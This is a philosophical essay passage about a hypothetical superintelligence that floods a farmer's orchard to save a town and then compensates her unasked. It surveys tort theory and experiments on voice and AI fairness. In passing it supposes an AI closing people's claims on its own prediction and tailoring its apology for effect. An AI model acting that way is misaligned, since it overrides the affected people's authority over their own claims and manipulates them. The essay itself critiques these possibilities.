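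Gardner's argument also helps with the doubt about whether the superintelligence did wrong, given that it saved a town. He thinks people owe repair for breaching an obligation even when the breach was justified, and cites *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910). In that case, a crew sensibly kept a steamship tied to someone else's dock during a storm, and the Minnesota Supreme Court still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. So if the superintelligence had an obligation not to flood Mara's land, it owes her for the trees even if it was right to save the town.

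### A power that the victim may leave unused

The American legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky developed the rival theory. In *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*, Zipursky (2003) points out that American tort law does not itself require wrongdoers to pay. Someone who misses a payment under a contract commits a legal wrong and may owe interest from the day the money was due. But a driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian can wait for her to sue, even if he knows he will lose, and waiting does not add to what he owes. Zipursky concludes that the driver has a liability and not a duty, meaning that he has to pay only if the pedestrian uses her legal power against him.

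Zipursky also doubts that people are morally obliged to pay as much as courts award. He imagines a lawyer named Smothers who invites her colleagues to dinner without shovelling her driveway properly. One of them, Jones, falls and tears a ligament in his knee. A jury could reasonably award him $555,000 for his medical bills, lost wages, pain and missed ski holiday, although his insurance has already covered $240,000 of that. Zipursky thinks nobody, including Jones, would blame Smothers for not sending him a cheque for $555,000.

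That seems right about the amount, but it doesn't show that she owes him nothing until he sues. If she didn't even offer to pay the bills his insurance didn't cover, their colleagues would probably think badly of her.

Zipursky can accept this. He says people who pay before anyone sues them often want to avoid a larger bill later, but some may have a moral duty to pay, perhaps because the victim needs the money or because lawsuits burden the courts. He denies only that tort law required them to pay before they were sued. So the civil-recourse theory, at least in his version, gives Mara no grounds to complain about receiving her money early.

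### Answering to the victim

The theory does suggest another complaint she might make. Goldberg and Zipursky think tort law is about wrongs, and that the victim is entitled to respond to the person who wronged her. They object to the corrective-justice theorist Jules Coleman, who wrote that "Tort law is about messes" and that the court only has to decide who cleans up. If Coleman were right, the superintelligence would have done everything it could be asked to do, because it cleaned up its own mess.

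They have sometimes described this response as a kind of retaliation. If retaliation were the point, paying Mara early would deprive her of a chance to retaliate, though retaliating against a superintelligence would do her little good. Darwall and Darwall (2011), in *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability*, argue that retaliation belongs to honour cultures, where an insulted man loses face until he returns the insult. They think a plaintiff who sues is instead demanding that the defendant answer to her, and accepting that she would have to answer to him if she had wronged him.

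Someone can repair a wrong without answering for it to the person wronged. Suppose someone takes Mara's bicycle and puts it back before she notices. She has everything she had before, but he has not answered to her for taking it. The superintelligence did better, since it told her about the flood and explained it. It could accept that it was answerable to her without waiting for a lawsuit, just as an honest driver can stop after an accident and give his name.

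The duty and the power are also easier to combine than the dispute suggests. In a footnote, Darwall and Darwall observe that a duty to repair an injury is a duty to the injured person. If, as they believe, the person to whom a duty is owed has authority over it, she gains that authority when the wrongdoer gains the duty. He should then pay without waiting for her to claim redress, and she can release him at any time until he does.

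Zipursky considers a different compromise, in which the duty exists from the start but takes effect only when the victim sues. He calls this incoherent, because her silence would cancel the duty and her lawsuit would revive it. The combined view avoids this problem because it doesn't treat silence as a waiver. If Zipursky is right about American tort law, the combined view doesn't describe that law accurately, but it seems to describe well what people owe one another.

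### What is hers to decide

According to Darwall and Darwall, the victim has discretion over several things, and may combine them as she likes. Mara can decide:

- whether to press a claim at all
- what form of redress to ask for
- whether to waive some or all of it
- whether to forgive

Whether to accept compensation and whether to forgive are separate decisions for the person wronged. She might take the money and stay angry, or forgive the superintelligence and still expect full payment.

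A perfect predictor could pay the person wronged before she had to press a claim for money. It could often choose the right form of redress too. Gardner notes that there may be several next-best things to do after a broken promise, and that the people involved may have to agree on one. If a father can't take his children to the beach as he promised, he might offer the ice rink. If he knows for certain that they would choose the ice rink, he can book it without asking them, and they will probably be delighted.

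Predicting the form of redress is riskier when the choice is hard to undo. Gardner gives practical reasons why courts usually award money: judges can supervise a payment more easily than other remedies, and it doesn't force two people who have fallen out to work together. Money also lets the victim decide what to do with it.

The superintelligence cannot waive a wronged person's claim for her, however sure it is that she would. Forgiveness is even harder to do on someone's behalf. Darwall and Darwall describe it as the victim somehow moving past her resentment, and nobody else can do that for her, any more than they can fall asleep for her. Even if the superintelligence knows that she will forgive it next April, she has not forgiven it yet. If it ended its letter by thanking her for her forgiveness, the superintelligence would be thanking her for something she had not done.

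Acting for a wrongdoer is much easier than acting for a victim. Gardner thinks an insurer, or a bailiff acting for a court, can carry out a wrongdoer's duty to repair for him. Someone can also act for a victim, as a parent does for a child or a lawyer for a client, but only with authority from her or from the law. No sensible court would appoint the driver who hit a child to decide on the child's behalf whether the driver had paid enough. If the superintelligence closes the matter because it predicts that Mara would be satisfied, it has appointed itself to act for her.

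### A million settlements

Suppose a superintelligence running a water system makes a mistake that leaves a million people ill for a week. It predicts that each of them would accept 2,000 dollars as settlement, so it pays them all and closes their files. If its predictions are 99.9 percent accurate, 999,000 of those people would have agreed to the settlement and 1,000 would not.

The superintelligence can defend settling every claim in advance by pointing out that if people had to apply, perhaps a fifth of the million, or 200,000 people, would never get round to it and would go unpaid. That is a very good reason to pay everyone, but not to refuse further claims. The superintelligence could pay the whole million and tell them that they may still ask for more, ask for something else or go to court. Nearly all of them would throw the notice away, but the thousand who wanted to pursue a claim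 still could.

The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a system could have no information about these people, predict that everyone would accept, and still be right 99.9 percent of the time. It would be wrong about all thousand people who would refuse. They might include a woman whose kidneys never recovered and an engineer who wants to see the plant's records, and people like them have the most use for a power to refuse.

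A system that really could tell people apart would do better. Suppose 100,000 people would refuse a settlement and 900,000 would accept one, and the system is wrong about 0.1 percent of each group. It would settle with 100 people against their will and leave 900 waiting for money they would gladly have taken. That is still a thousand mistakes, but the 900 can correct theirs by asking, while the 100 can do so only if someone will reopen their files.

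Even if the superintelligence makes no errors, so that everyone it settles with would have said yes, a person's answer can depend on when and how she hears the offer. Mara might accept 40,000 dollars on Monday, when a letter arrives from the bank, and refuse it on Friday, after her neighbour mentions that he got 60,000. Both predictions would be correct, so someone has to decide which day counts, and here that would be the party that owes her the money.

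The amount paid raises the same problem. People who would accept 2,000 dollars might, on average, also accept 1,500. By paying each person the least she would take, the superintelligence could save 500 million dollars without making a false prediction. A perfect predictor would know each person's lowest price, which people can keep secret in ordinary bargaining.

An independent court could deal with both problems by setting a fair sum and fair conditions for the prediction. These people would still not have decided anything themselves. With a week's illness and 2,000 dollars at stake, most of them would probably not mind, and it would be odd to insist that they should.

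But it can matter later that the person never made the decision. A man who would have signed a settlement in March may fall ill again in June. If he had signed, the settlement would bind him even if he now regretted it. He didn't sign, and he isn't bound merely because he would have, just as nobody can break a promise he would have made but didn't. To end the matter, the superintelligence has to ask him. If it is certain that nobody would ever want to reopen a case, it loses nothing by leaving the cases open.

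### Apologising before anyone complains

Mara could claim more than money. She might also want an apology, and Darwall and Darwall argue that an apology needs someone to receive it. A sincere confession that a victim finds in the wrongdoer's diary is not an apology, though it might have been if he had addressed it to her. The victim must be able to choose whether to accept an apology.

None of this requires Mara to complain first. People usually think better of an unprompted apology, and the superintelligence could properly have told her about the flood and apologised for it in the same paragraph of its letter. It could also have apologised the day before the flood, as a dentist does before an injection, although she would then have had a chance to object.

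*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by robots and other artificial agents. It lists twelve components of an apology and illustrates them with a café server, Taylor, who spills coffee over a customer's book while looking at a phone. Taylor admits being careless, expresses regret, offers to replace the book and asks the customer, Ashley, for forgiveness. Taylor also watches how Ashley reacts, then replaces the book and puts the phone away. Taylor can begin apologizing before Ashley says anything, but an apology that includes listening and asking for forgiveness needs Ashley to take part.

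An artificial agent could do most of what is on the list. It could admit the fault, replace the book and stop making the same mistake, but regret is more difficult. Gardner thinks that some gestures, such as sending flowers, are ways of apologising and work only if the sender has the right feeling or can pretend to have it. A court can arrange payment without the wrongdoer's help, but it cannot feel sorry on his behalf. If an apology has to express a feeling, a machine that feels nothing can only pretend to apologise.

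Darwall and Darwall put more weight on acknowledgment. They describe an apology as holding oneself answerable to the person one has wronged, which recognises her authority to demand an answer. A machine without second-personal competence could produce only the wording, but one with it could hold itself answerable even if it felt nothing. Mara would then get an acknowledgment without remorse, which is perhaps what people get from many governments and companies. It seems fair to call this an apology, though a rather cold one, as long as the machine doesn't claim to feel terrible.

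Researchers in this field mostly study apology as a way to repair trust. Harland and colleagues mention an early study in which an apology did much to restore people's liking for a robot but less to restore their opinion of its intelligence. They also warn that people who trust a system too much may rely on it when they shouldn't. A superintelligence could choose its apology to Mara, like its explanation, for the effect it would have on her.

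### Offering redress and closing the matter

In 2006 Jose Gomez received an unwanted text message advertising the US Navy. He sued the marketing company, Campbell-Ewald, on behalf of himself and others who had received the message. The company offered him 1,503 dollars per message, enough to cover his own claim in full, and he let the offer lapse. It then argued that there was nothing left to dispute. In 2016 the US Supreme Court ruled that an offer Gomez hadn't accepted did not end his case.

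Gomez had an understandable reason to refuse full payment, since he was also suing on behalf of other people. Mara might have an understandable reason too, such as wanting a public hearing about flooding or thinking that accepting the money would look like approval.

The Supreme Court did not decide what would happen if a company put the full amount into an account payable to the plaintiff and a court then entered judgment for him. The superintelligence did something similar when it paid Mara, except that no court was involved.

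Whether the superintelligence is offering Mara redress or closing the matter depends on the terms of the payment. In much of the United States, a creditor who cashes a cheque marked as full payment of a disputed debt can lose the right to claim the rest, but she can choose not to cash it. Mara wouldn't have that choice if the superintelligence put 40,000 dollars into her account and declared the matter settled. It would be making an offer if it told her that she could keep the money while she decided, dispute the amount before someone it did not control, and send the money back if she preferred.

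The most generous redress can leave the person wronged with the least to decide. Suppose Mara had spent a month at her sister's after the flood, and the superintelligence had used the time to clear the silt from her orchard and replant it with full-grown trees of the same varieties in the same rows. This would have repaired more of the damage than money could. But money would have let her choose what to do with the land, and she might have been thinking of giving up fruit and keeping goats.

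## What experiments show about being heard when the outcome is settled

Mara might want to tell the superintelligence what she thought of the flood even if she already had her money and could not change anything. Psychologists call the chance to state one's case "voice", and they have argued for about fifty years over why people like it. In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker suggested that people like it because it helps them get the result they want. If that were the only reason, Mara would not value voice once everything was settled.

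Most of these experiments measure how fair people feel a procedure is, and a few measure what people do. Neither kind can show who has authority, since people can feel fairly treated by someone who has no right to decide for them. But experiments can test the factual assumption that someone who already has what she is owed won't miss having a say. That assumption makes settling demands in advance look harmless.

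### Students who spoke too late

The best-known test is a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley. They asked undergraduates to draw up class schedules and set them a target. Some students could say what they thought the target should be before the experimenter set it. Others heard the target first and then gave their opinion, when it could no longer change the target. The rest were given the target without being asked for their opinion. Students who had spoken beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who weren't asked.

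So people seem to value voice partly for reasons other than influence. The usual explanation is that an authority shows people, by listening, that it respects their opinions and counts them as full members of the group. This is close to Waldron's reason for holding hearings. On this evidence, a superintelligence that paid Mara first and listened to her afterwards would do better than one that only paid her, but not as well as one that listened before it moved the river.

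The students may not have believed it was too late, however. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, cite research in which people who spoke after a decision often thought they might still affect what they got. A football manager who shouts at the referee after a penalty rarely expects him to reverse it, but may hope to influence his next decision. Mara could have similar hopes about next spring's flood. If she knew the superintelligence had already taken account of everything she was going to say, she might get less out of saying it.

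People might benefit from a chance to speak even if they don't use it. *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, in which researchers varied whether people had an opportunity to speak and recorded whether they used it. Having the opportunity predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but speaking did not. This fits the idea of settling a million claims and leaving the files open, since most people would benefit from a notice that they could still speak, even if they threw it away. But with only 100 students, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from speaking.

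The wider literature also suggests that people care about more than a good outcome. *Justice at the millennium*, a 2001 meta-analysis of 183 studies, mostly about workplaces, separated the fairness of outcomes from the fairness of procedures, personal treatment and the information people receive. People who rated one kind of fairness highly tended to rate the others highly too, but each kind still helped to explain their overall judgments of fairness. This finding is about procedures in general and doesn't isolate the effect of being heard after a decision.

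### Twenty-one uses for a cardboard box

Hildreth and colleagues tested whether voice makes people expect to win. They gave 129 American students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and told them the more creative half would each win five dollars. The experimenter then said that people normally explained why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenter let some students do this, but told the others there was no time and had them write about their home towns instead.

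The students who had argued their case were more confident of winning. But half would win whatever anyone wrote, so the opportunity to argue could not have improved everyone's chances. People often make this kind of mistake. In an earlier study that Hildreth and colleagues describe, students thought they had a 70 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about television sitcoms, but only a 6 per cent chance in one about the native plants of the Amazon. They overlooked that their opponent would also find the plant questions hard.

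Hildreth and colleagues conclude from their two studies that raised hopes of winning account for only part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness. In the cardboard-box experiment, students' confidence that they would win had almost no correlation with how fair they thought the procedure was (0.035, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

That part would be a problem for an honest superintelligence. If it invited the whole town to comment on a plan it was certain to keep, many people would expect changes. It would have to tell them that their comments would not change the plan, and would then find out how much they valued being heard for other reasons.

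The experiment may also exaggerate what people lose by not being heard. The experimenter mentioned a chance to speak and then took it away, which Hildreth and colleagues acknowledge can increase the contrast between the groups. Mara's case is milder because she found 40,000 dollars on her bank statement without anyone having offered her a hearing and then cancelled it.

### When a hearing makes things worse

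In the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues described a "frustration effect", in which people who had stated their views and still got a poor result were sometimes more dissatisfied than people who had never had a say. This happened particularly when they learned that others also thought the result unfair. Someone who has not spoken can suppose that the decision-maker overlooked her view, but once she has spoken, she has to conclude that he heard it and was unmoved, or that he asked only for appearances.

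*When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments that compared being heard before a decision with being heard after it, under leaders who seemed either very confident or not. Being heard afterwards made people angrier and more inclined to withdraw than being heard beforehand, but only when the leader seemed very confident. A superintelligence that told Mara it was 99.9 per cent sure it had flooded the right field, and then asked for her thoughts, would be a very confident leader listening after the decision, and it could hardly solve the problem by pretending to have doubts.

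Some people would rather not be asked for their views. Platow, Huo and colleagues (2015) point out that researchers have usually given or denied people a voice without first finding out whether they wanted or expected one. The experiments therefore can't show how many people in Mara's town would miss a hearing if the money arrived without one. Some of them might find it a chore to be asked for comments.

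### The stranger in the other room

In *Anticipated verbal feedback induces altruistic behavior* (2008), Ellingsen and Johannesson studied how expecting to hear from someone affects the person with the power. They recruited 276 students at the Stockholm School of Economics and paired them up. One student in each pair received six 20-kronor notes, worth about 16 dollars in total, and went behind a screen to decide how many to leave in an envelope for the other student, who was in another room and had no say in the decision. Neither student knew who the other was, and they played only once.

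In 85 of the pairs, but not the other 53, the recipient could write a message to the divider after opening the envelope. The dividers knew beforehand which group they were in.

| | No message possible | Message possible |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given | 24.84% | 34.12% |
| Dividers who gave nothing | 42% | 21% |
| Dividers who gave half | 30% | 48% |

The prospect of a letter raised the average recipient's share by about 11 kronor and halved the number of empty envelopes. All 18 recipients who got nothing wrote back, and 17 of them expressed disapproval, often in foul language. One threatened to find the divider, who was anonymous. Of the 41 who received half, 38 also wrote, nearly all of them with praise. People evidently like to give their opinion even when they have nothing to complain about, at least when doing so is easy and free.

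The recipients could not punish anyone. Ellingsen and Johannesson compare them with recipients in the ultimatum game, who can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. In an earlier experiment with very similar students, dividers in that game offered about 35 per cent. The chance to write a rude note therefore seems to have raised offers about as much as the power to reject them. The comparison is rough because students were not randomly assigned between the two games.

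This counts against part of Hume's prediction about how the strong will treat the weak. The Swedish recipients were almost as helpless as the creatures he imagined, but being able to put their resentment in writing was enough to change what many of the dividers did. It worked because the dividers cared what a stranger thought of them. Ellingsen and Johannesson attribute this to shame and pride, though they did not measure anyone's emotions. A superintelligence might feel neither, in which case Mara's letter could persuade it only if she was right.

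When recipients couldn't write, a divider could still predict that someone who opened an empty envelope would be angry, but he wouldn't have to read about it. Ellingsen and Johannesson think people feel less shame when they only know that someone is justifiably angry than when they face her or read her message. If they are right, people who merely foresee a complaint behave worse than people who also know that it can reach them. That is a reason to make sure Mara can always write to the superintelligence, even if it never gives her cause to. But the reason applies to a machine only if the machine also treats a complaint it will receive differently from one it has only predicted.

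None of this shows that the dividers thought the strangers were entitled to anything. Someone who leaves 60 kronor in the envelope to avoid an insulting letter is trying to control the recipient's reaction, much as a superintelligence would be if it paid Mara to keep her quiet.

The result also calls for some caution. In a similar, independent experiment, Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser also found that people gave more when the recipient could write to them, but the effect was smaller and there was no comparable rise in equal splits. They had asked recipients not to use foul or threatening language, and had not required dividers to read the messages. Ellingsen and Johannesson think this explains the difference, which is plausible, since a polite message that dividers can leave unread would do little to deter them from keeping more.

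In another experiment, Xiao and Houser let recipients in the ultimatum game send a message along with their decision. These recipients rejected unfair offers less often than recipients who couldn't send one. Rejecting an offer costs the recipient her share, so some people apparently give up money to express disapproval, but keep it when they can express their disapproval another way. Mara could likewise keep the 40,000 dollars and write the superintelligence an angry letter.

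### Appealing against a machine

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found in two experiments that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human. Giving the parties a hearing before the AI judge narrowed the gap. People doubted the AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness more than its willingness to let them speak. Most people had not yet used a chatbot at the time, and a superintelligence with an excellent record would presumably remove many of those doubts.

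Leaving the final decision to a human also makes the use of an algorithm seem fairer. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation but could ignore it. The third arrangement reduced the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. People may like it because they want to answer to another person, or only because they expect a person to catch the machine's mistakes.

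People may hardly care who decides when the stakes are lower. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) studied how topics were allocated at a university and found that people's view of the decision depended on whether they liked the outcome, not on whether a human or an AI had made it. Defenders of settling demands in advance would expect this. But a disappointing essay topic matters much less than a prison sentence or a flooded farm, so both results may be right.

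Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, used an AI system that decided on loans, and found that people it turned down judged it more favourably if they could appeal. But an appeal might get them the loan, so the finding doesn't show that they valued the chance to appeal for any other reason.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. Each participant chose between two hiring systems eight times. Among other features, the systems differed in whether an AI decided alone, whether rejected applicants could appeal to a human, and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent). The researchers varied the appeal and the error rate independently, so they could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

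Even so, a preference for the system with an appeal would not show that people wanted the appeal for any reason beyond correcting errors, because at any of those error rates it could still reverse a wrongful rejection. The evidence would be stronger if participants valued the appeal as much at a 10 per cent error rate as at 30 per cent. Someone who wanted it only to correct errors should value it about three times as much at the higher rate, provided the human reviewer was equally good at spotting mistakes at both. Even the most accurate system rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so participants never had to consider whether they would want an appeal against a machine that made no mistakes.

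It also matters who hears the appeal. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), an overview of research on contesting decisions, reports that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it than when a new one does. It also cites a study in which people who had challenged social media companies over removed posts complained of unclear instructions, of never getting a reply and of having no way to reach a human. A superintelligence could easily fix the instructions and reply within a second. Giving Mara's appeal to a new decision-maker would be harder, since anyone new would probably understand rivers less well than the superintelligence did.

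None of these experiments quite reproduces Mara's position, in which an agent foresaw her complaint and dealt with it before she knew she had one. Researchers could come closer by changing the Swedish game so that the divider receives a language model's prediction of what the recipient would write instead of her letter. If dividers gave as much as before, a predicted reproach would be restraining them as effectively as a real one. Researchers could also give every recipient half the money and ask how many kronor, if any, she would give back for the chance to write her own letter.
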